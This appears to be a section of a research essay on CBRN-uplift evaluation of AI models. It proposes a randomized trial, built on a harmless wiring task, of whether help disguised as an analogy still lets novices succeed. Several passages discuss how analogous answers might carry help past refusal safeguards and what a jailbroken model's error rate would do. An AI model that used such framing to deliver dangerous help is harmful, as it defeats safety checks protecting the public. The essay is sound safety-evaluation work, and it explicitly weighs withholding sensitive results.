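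The first half of this argument is sound when the plain answer is correct and the reader understands it. A beginner who has read that each lamp needs its own connection to the battery would gain nothing from a passage about waterwheels instead. But plain answers are sometimes wrong, and readers don't always understand them.

Teachers compare electric circuits to flowing water because many beginners can't follow a direct explanation. A reply full of technical terms could likewise help a novice less than a good analogy would. This is probably uncommon, since someone who doesn't understand a direct answer can ask the model for a simpler one. It is most likely to matter for someone who has only a saved text and can't ask follow-up questions.

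Incorrect answers are a more serious exception, given how often the 2025 models gave bad advice. Suppose 100 beginners try to glaze a pot, and 10 succeed with the internet alone. A model gives a second group the steps in the right order but a firing temperature that is far too high. Most trust it, and only 5 succeed. A third group gets the same steps in terms of baking. The analogy has no counterpart to the firing temperature, so they look it up on the packet of glaze, and 15 succeed. The plain answer has an uplift of −5 points and the analogous answer has an uplift of +5, only because the analogy left out the wrong temperature.

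This could happen in practice only if readers noticed the gap and had a reliable source to consult, and if the analogy didn't introduce worse mistakes. Still, an analogous answer isn't necessarily worse than a plain one that contains a confident error.

The second half of the argument is weaker because it treats the trial as if it measured the value of correct plain answers, when Hong and colleagues measured the value of access to the models. Participants had to think of the right questions, and many never used the right pieces of DNA. The uplift might have been much larger if every participant had been told the correct choice, and that would be the proper comparison for a disguised answer with the same content.

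The trial found no measurable uplift, but it doesn't rule one out. For the three core tasks, the 95% interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Taking the control group's 6.6% as exact, the true success rate with AI could plausibly be as high as 17%, an uplift of about 11 points. Even if the uplift from a plain answer is an upper limit for an analogous one, the trial puts that limit somewhere below about 11 points, not at zero. The trial also can't be used to calculate what share of the uplift an analogous answer retains, because dividing a gain by the measured uplift of −1.4 points would give a meaningless negative number.

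The trial's participants could get plain answers because the researchers had turned the classifiers off. With safeguards on, a member of the public who asks a dangerous question plainly may get a refusal. An analogous answer can easily help that person more than a refusal, even if it helps less than the plain answer the safeguards withheld.

Most importantly, any limit applies only to the models that people used, so results from a 2025 model that gave wrong advice don't limit how much a 2026 model could help by giving correct advice. In the DNA assembly task, the number of successes could have roughly doubled if everyone who requested materials had chosen correctly. This optimistically assumes that those who chose wrongly would have worked as well at the bench as those who chose correctly. The limit set by direct help would then rise too.

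The uplift from an analogous answer might not rise as fast. Newer models have improved at choosing exact pieces and methods, which an analogy conveys poorly. The share of uplift that an analogous answer retains could therefore fall while the danger grows. Suppose that plain help from an older model adds 2 points and an analogous answer keeps half of that, or 1 point. If plain help from a newer model adds 30 points and an analogous answer keeps only a fifth, it adds 6 points. The reader then loses a larger share of the help, but six times as many people succeed because of the analogous answer.

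## Designing a trial of help that arrives by analogy

Nobody appears to have published a trial that gives some people a plain answer and others the same answer by analogy, then compares how many complete a practical task. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares human trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from 2023 to 2026 by sample size, method and model, but not by the form the help took.

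Two experiments on other subjects come closer. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) tested 150 people on a strategy for choosing informative examples, first with electric circuits and then with water flow and another subject. Computer-generated explanations did not help them use the strategy or apply it to the other subjects. In *Transferable XAI* (2026), however, people who received explanations linking one subject to another remembered the relevant factors better than people who received no explanation or one without the link. But neither experiment had participants build or repair anything.

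Published guidance covers most of the decisions in a trial of analogous answers. It includes the interviews by Paskov and colleagues and the 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities and gives preliminary advice on uplift trials in an appendix. METR, which evaluates AI models, has published lessons from the eight-week laboratory trial. The design that combines this advice is a proposal that nobody has tried.

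### Four versions of the same help

Suppose the task is to build a small signal box from a battery pack, two lamps and a tray of parts. Pressing a button has to light one lamp at once and the other about five seconds later. Each lamp has to keep working if somebody unplugs the other.

A technician on the research team writes a one-page plain answer, and the team rewrites it in terms of water. The second lamp becomes a waterwheel whose valve opens only when a tank has filled through a narrow pipe. The tank stands for a capacitor, which stores charge, and the valve stands for a transistor, which here acts as an electrically controlled switch. The team then randomly assigns each participant to one of four groups, or arms. The success rates in the table are invented.

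| Arm | What participants get besides the internet | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | an article on the history of signal lamps | 10% |
| Plain answer | instructions about batteries, lamps and wires | 40% |
| Analogous answer | the same instructions in terms of pumps, wheels and pipes | 20% |
| Analogous answer with the correspondence | the water instructions and a list of which part stands for which | 30% |

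The retained share is (20 − 10) / (40 − 10), or one third. When readers are given the correspondence, it is (30 − 10) / (40 − 10), or two thirds. The water version therefore lowers readers' results by 20 points. Trouble matching the parts accounts for 10 of these, and the other 10 come from trouble adapting the instructions and from details that have no counterpart in water, such as which leg of the transistor goes where.

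The trial needs no jailbreak, because no safeguard blocks instructions for wiring lamps. Nikolić and colleagues also used harmless questions, but they first made models refuse them. The team writes all the material itself and chooses one ordinary analogy of the kind teachers use, without comparing several to find the most effective. After a pilot, it may correct mistakes and unclear sentences on every page, but it does not keep revising the water page to raise the success rate. A low retained share would therefore not set an upper limit, since another analogy might preserve more.

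The water page should still contain everything on the plain page that has a counterpart in water. Team members can check this by comparing the pages line by line and listing what is missing. Asking an expert whether the water page looks complete would be less reliable, because experts can fill gaps without noticing.

AI models often change or are superseded during a trial, and printed pages also avoid this problem. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse more requests after an update, and that the team could no longer use the earlier version. METR reports that four new frontier models came out during the laboratory trial. A printed page stays the same throughout, so the trial's results would not become outdated each time a company releases a model.

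The disadvantage of a page is that participants can't ask it questions. A later trial could let them send questions to a team member who replies only in terms of water. If researchers used a real AI model instead, they would have to use the same version throughout and train participants in every arm to use AI tools. McCaslin and colleagues warn that training only the participants with AI could also teach them something about the subject, which would inflate the measured uplift.

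Each person should take part in only one arm, because someone who has read the plain answer can't forget it before trying the analogous one, and practice with one analogy may make the next easier. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) describes other designs, including crossover trials, which usually need fewer people but have each person work under several conditions in turn.

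### A task that the internet has not already solved

Romero-Severson and colleagues list five requirements for a stand-in task. In order of importance, it should be safe, resolving, representative, segmented and objective. "Safe" means that neither the correct procedure nor likely mistakes should hurt anyone. The signal box should therefore have a battery pack that limits the current, so that even a badly wired circuit can't burn anyone.

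A resolving task is one that few people in the control group can finish, which leaves room for uplift. The retained share can be measured only if the plain answer also helps a great deal, so everyday tasks that online guides already explain are unsuitable. For the signal box, the team could design its own circuit board, which no website describes.

Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggest making a task harder by limiting the time or leaving out some supplies. In the marching band experiments, however, the better hint improved accuracy only under the shorter time limit. A short limit could therefore produce uplift from help that a patient person would not need. A better design would allow, say, four hours and record when each person finishes, so that the team can also calculate the uplift after one or two hours.

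It is harder to tell whether the task is representative. The lamp lights or stays dark within seconds, so someone who has misread the water page can try again immediately, while mistakes with cells may take days to show. The signal box could therefore make analogous answers look more useful than they would be for slow work. A second task with delayed results would help test this. Participants could shape a pot from an unusual clay and write a firing schedule, and a technician could fire the pot after they leave. Only the team would have the instructions for that clay.

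Even two tasks would leave many questions open. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that finding no uplift on one route to a goal doesn't rule out uplift on others. The same expert suggested asking specialists and decision-makers, before the trial, how well the task represents the real concern. Their answers would be more credible then, since nobody could call the task unrealistic just because they disliked the result.

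Asking only for a written plan is cheaper and can cover more routes, but many of the practitioners consulted by McCaslin and colleagues strongly doubted that such tasks represent real ones. For analogous answers, a written plan would measure matching and adaptation but not whether people can carry it out.

### Who takes part and which tools they use

The trial should recruit people with different levels of training, because an analogous answer may help them by different amounts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends reporting uplift separately for each relevant user group. For the signal box, the groups could be people who have never studied electronics, people who have completed one introductory course, and working technicians. A short test before the trial would check that each person is in the right group. A second test would cover plumbing, since someone who doesn't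 understand valves may struggle with the water page for that reason alone.

The team should then randomly assign people to the four arms separately within each group, so that technicians don't end up mostly in one arm. This does not make the groups large enough to compare. By the rule of thumb in *Principles and Guidelines*, testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times as many people as testing the effect itself. For a first trial with limited money, the team might therefore recruit only beginners and people who have taken one course. That trial could give early evidence on whether partial training helps people use an analogy, but probably not a firm answer.

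Nobody can recruit real attackers, so any group of participants is a substitute. Students and company employees are convenient, but McCaslin and colleagues warn that an AI company's staff may have more technical skill than many of the people who cause concern. Coworkers may also share answers. The team should publish how it recruited participants, how it defined "novice", and what education and relevant experience the participants had.

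Paying a bonus for a working signal box raises a similar problem. It gives people a reason to persist, as someone with a serious goal would, but also a reason to cheat. The experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested lending people restricted laptops, blocking certain websites and scheduling the groups at different times. They also suggested an amnesty after the trial, so people could admit to breaking the rules without losing their pay.

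All four arms should have the ordinary internet but no AI tools, not even the AI answers in search engines. Otherwise a participant could ask a chatbot to explain the water page in terms of circuits. The chatbot would probably answer because the subject is harmless, but its safeguards might stop it if the subject were dangerous. Allowing chatbots could therefore exaggerate the value of an analogous answer. The ban also means that the baseline is no longer today's internet and that the trial measures only what people can do without a chatbot to translate the analogy. The published result should state both limits.

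In most uplift trials, participants know whether they have an AI model, and their expectations may affect how hard they work. Here everyone gets a page of about the same length, and the team doesn't describe the other versions until the trial is over. People in the control arm may guess that their page is useless, but they are less likely to give up than people who know that others have a chatbot. They lose a few minutes reading it, which hardly matters over four hours.

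### Separate outcomes for the four steps

The main outcome is whether a participant's own signal box works. To find out why people fail, the team also needs to measure whether they notice the analogy, match it to their own problem, adapt the solution and carry it out.

| Step | What the team records |
|---|---|
| Noticing | whether people return to the relevant sentence when a fault appears later |
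| Matching | which electrical part they think each part of the water system stands for |
| Adapting | whether their wiring diagram and choice of parts would work |
| Carrying out | whether they can build the box from a correct diagram |

Participants know from the start that their page applies to the task, so the four arms don't test whether they would notice that themselves. The trial can still test whether they notice when a particular sentence becomes relevant. Once a participant's box works, an observer could replace a clean contact with a dirty one, which would make a lamp glow dimly. Both sets of instructions would mention the cause, but the water version would describe it as a partly blocked pipe. The observer would record whether the participant returns to that sentence without a prompt. The team could give a finished box to participants whose own boxes never worked.

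A separate small experiment could test whether people choose the right source. *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (2025) gave business students two stories and two problems, with each story relevant to only one of the problems. Researchers could likewise hand out pages about two water systems, only one of which works like the signal box.

The team should ask people to list the correspondences after the task, because asking beforehand might prompt them to think about the analogy more carefully. They have to draw the wiring diagram before they start, because a diagram drawn after an hour of trial and error would show what they learned at the workbench. In the laboratory trial, Rodriguez and colleagues distinguished a wrong plan from poor technique only months later, when they read participants' notebooks and conversations.

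After the main attempt, everyone who failed gets a correct diagram and tries again. Romero-Severson and colleagues call this segmentation, meaning that people can attempt each part of the task even if they failed the one before. Without it, the team could measure building skill only in people who had planned well. Those people might also be better with their hands, so comparing them across arms would no longer be a fair randomized comparison. Second attempts can't replace the main outcome, because people have already had practice.

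A simple device can test the finished box by pressing the button, timing the second lamp and unplugging each lamp in turn. This removes most of the judgement from the main result. Two graders should score the diagrams independently and in random order, after someone has removed any notes about water that reveal which arm the participant was in. They should score only what the participant drew. *Principles and Guidelines* suggests a minimum for agreement between graders, such as 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement.

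### Errors that make uplift negative

An analogous answer can leave people worse off than using the internet alone if the answer is wrong or if they take a correct one too literally. The four arms can detect only the second problem, because the team checks that its instructions are correct. For example, a participant who copies "open the valve" literally could spend an hour looking for a broken lamp. The statistical test should therefore be two-sided, to detect harm as well as benefit.

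Before anyone presses the button, the team should ask participants how sure they are that the box will work. People with the water page might fail as often as people with only the internet, yet be far more confident. That would matter little in a task with instant feedback, but in a project that takes weeks, they might keep building on a mistake that a less confident person would have checked for. Recording the time between a mistake and its discovery would give a rough idea of how much this sets them back.

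To study wrong answers, the team could add two smaller arms, one with the plain page and one with the water page, and put the same harmless mistake in both. For example, the instructions could put the narrow pipe, and the resistor it stands for, in the wrong place, so that the second lamp lights immediately. Researchers could then see whether the water version makes the mistake harder to find. This would deceive participants, so an ethics board would have to approve it and the team would have to explain the deception afterwards.

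The results would also help connect the trial with tests of AI models. Suppose that 20% of people succeed with a correct water page but only 4% with a wrong one, compared with 10% who have only the internet. If a jailbroken model gets one answer in four wrong, the average success rate is 0.75 × 20% plus 0.25 × 4%, or 16%. The uplift falls from 10 points to 6. If the plain answer is always right and still adds 30 points, the retained share falls from one third to one fifth. The average uplift becomes negative only when more than five answers in eight are wrong. But an average can hide a serious difference between people who test each step and people who trust whatever they read.

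### How many people the trial needs

The number of participants needed depends on how large an effect the team wants to detect. Researchers often plan for 80% power, which gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the assumed difference if it is real. They also often use a 5% test, which gives a false alarm one time in 20 when there is no difference. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a stricter limit of 0.5% for new claims, because early false alarms can mislead a young field. The table shows the approximate number of people needed in each arm for 80% power.

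| Success rates in the two arms | 5% test | 0.5% test |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 40% (internet and plain answer) | 32 | 54 |
| 10% and 20% (internet and analogous answer) | 199 | 338 |
| 5% and 7% (a small effect on a hard task) | 2,200 | 3,750 |

A trial large enough to show that the plain answer works can thus be far too small to show whether the analogous one does. With the invented rates, the analogous answer gives a third of the uplift, and detecting it takes six times as many people. A trial with four arms of 200 people, 800 in all, would have only about a 64% chance of showing that the correspondence raises success from 20% to 30%.

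The stricter test is less clearly right for safety research. With 199 people per arm, it would miss a real 10-point uplift about half the time. A missed uplift could lead a company to weaken a safeguard, which may be worse than a false alarm. The team could reasonably use the 5% test if it publishes the exact probability and the range of plausible effects, so readers who want stronger evidence can judge for themselves.

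A trial with 800 people may be realistic, because a half-day task with batteries and lamps should cost much less per person than eight weeks in a biology laboratory. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. METR considers skilled staff a greater obstacle than money. For comparison, half of the 16 studies discussed by Paskov and colleagues had 110 participants or fewer, and only three had more than 1,000.

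The main result should include everyone the team assigns to an arm, even people who leave early. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared how well two AI models helped novices write a plan, and excluded one participant who did not finish. In a trial of analogies, such exclusions could seriously distort the result. If readers confused by the water page leave and the team excludes them, the remaining readers will make the page look more useful than it was.

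### When the retained share is too unstable to report

The retained share is a ratio of two uncertain numbers, so it is less precise than either. With 200 people per arm and the invented rates, the 95% interval runs from about 22 to 38 points for the plain answer's uplift and from about 11% to 57% for the retained share. A trial of this size would have a good chance of detecting both uplifts, but it would leave unclear whether the analogy preserves a tenth of the help or more than half.

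The problem becomes much worse when the plain answer adds little. Suppose that 10 of 200 people succeed with the internet, 14 with the plain answer and 12 with the analogous answer. The uplifts are 2 points and 1 point, so the retained share is 50%. With the same result for the analogous answer, the share would be 200% if three fewer people had succeeded with the plain answer, and −200% if five fewer had. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

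If the data are consistent with no uplift from the plain answer, they set no useful limit on the retained share. The team should therefore always report both uplifts in percentage points, and add the retained share only if the plain answer's uplift is clearly above zero, for instance if the lower end of its interval is at least 10 points. The team has to choose this rule before the trial, or it could report the share only when the result looks convenient.

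A trial that finds no difference can also be misleading. If each arm has 200 people and 10% succeed in both the internet arm and the analogous-answer arm, the 95% interval for the difference still runs from about −6 to +6 percentage points. To claim that the analogy gives almost no help, the team would have to state beforehand how much uplift it considers negligible and show that the whole interval lies below that level.

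### Testing a hypothesis or describing what people do

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should not aim for statistical power. They write that people differ too much in ability, temperament and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure. They would rather record the number and type of mistakes at each stage and treat observations of how people work as equally important results. They add that regulators don't currently need one unambiguous answer.

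Much of this advice suits analogous answers. If 20% of people succeed with the water page, that figure alone doesn't show whether the others ignored the page, matched the wrong parts or connected a wire badly. An observer who hears someone say "so the tank must be the battery" learns where the analogy failed. A few dozen such observations could reveal problems that researchers had not thought to measure.

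The argument against statistical tests is less convincing. Large differences between people are a good reason to use random assignment and bigger groups, but not to abandon the tests. Companies also make yes-or-no decisions about releasing models and adding safeguards, and small trials already inform some of them. Beam's developers used a small trial as one input to their assessment of the model's biological risk, although *Beam Model Technical Report* acknowledges that its results were not statistically significant and that it covered only one pathogen. The control group had another AI model, so the trial also could not measure uplift over the internet alone.

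The alternative sample-size rule from Romero-Severson and colleagues can make the group with AI too small to detect rare successes reliably. They suggest that this group should be about as large as one divided by the chance that an attacker gives up after a failure. If that chance is 1%, the group should have about 100 people, which they consider enough to detect a success that occurs 1% of the time. But a group of 100 has only about a 63% chance of including even one such success. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 300 people, and without an equally careful control group, nobody could tell whether the help had caused the success.

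A trial of the signal box can both compare success rates across all 800 people and have observers closely follow a random 20 in each arm, some of whom think aloud. Thinking aloud may change how people reason, so the team should check whether the 80 people observed succeed more often than the rest. Laboratory studies with ten participants are too small to do both, and a careful description is more useful for them than a test that has almost no chance of detecting a difference.

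### What to register and what to withhold

Before recruiting anyone, the team should publicly register its main outcome, sample size, definition of a novice and method of analysis. The main outcome should be a single comparison, such as the share of people whose box works when they have the analogous answer versus the internet alone. Otherwise the team could measure matching, speed, confidence and many other things, then emphasize whichever gave the most striking result.

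The registration should also explain what the results would mean. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers who test AI models to state which scores would be strong evidence that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and when they decided this. A team testing analogous answers could similarly commit to treating an uplift of 10 points as a serious concern. It should also collect expert forecasts in advance. METR reports that such forecasts were very useful after the laboratory trial because they showed how much the result had surprised people.

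*Principles and Guidelines* includes a template for stating results without exaggeration. For the invented data, the statement might be that, among people untrained in electronics, the water page raised the share who built a working signal box within four hours by 10 points (95% interval 3 to 17), compared with the internet without AI tools. Extending this to technicians, other analogies or biology would require further evidence.

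*Principles and Guidelines* recommends sharing data, materials and code so that others can check and repeat the work. But detailed results could also show which kinds of analogy preserve the most help, and someone could use them to disguise a dangerous request. Even though the subject of each page is harmless, a ranking of analogies by how well they work might apply to any subject.

For sensitive tests, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer leave the risky details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and publish a statement from that body. Experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues likewise favoured giving different audiences different levels of detail, and one proposed an advisory board to review the risks.

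The public report could describe the tasks in general terms and give the number of people in each arm, their training, the success rates, both uplifts and the rules about tools. The team would withhold the analogous pages, any comparison between analogies, and the observations that show which wording helped readers. If the trial used several tasks, the team would publish one combined figure for the analogous answers.

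Withholding details would make the study harder to check, and a company could use secrecy to hide an embarrassing result. Before seeing any data, the team should therefore agree with an independent body on what to withhold, and commit to publishing the main success rates whatever they are. The independent body should receive the full data and repeat the analysis.

Other researchers could still repeat the trial by writing their own water page for the same kind of task. This would be a better test than reusing the original page, because it would show whether the result depended on one team's wording. But if the two pages gave very different results, the teams should not publish the reasons for the difference.
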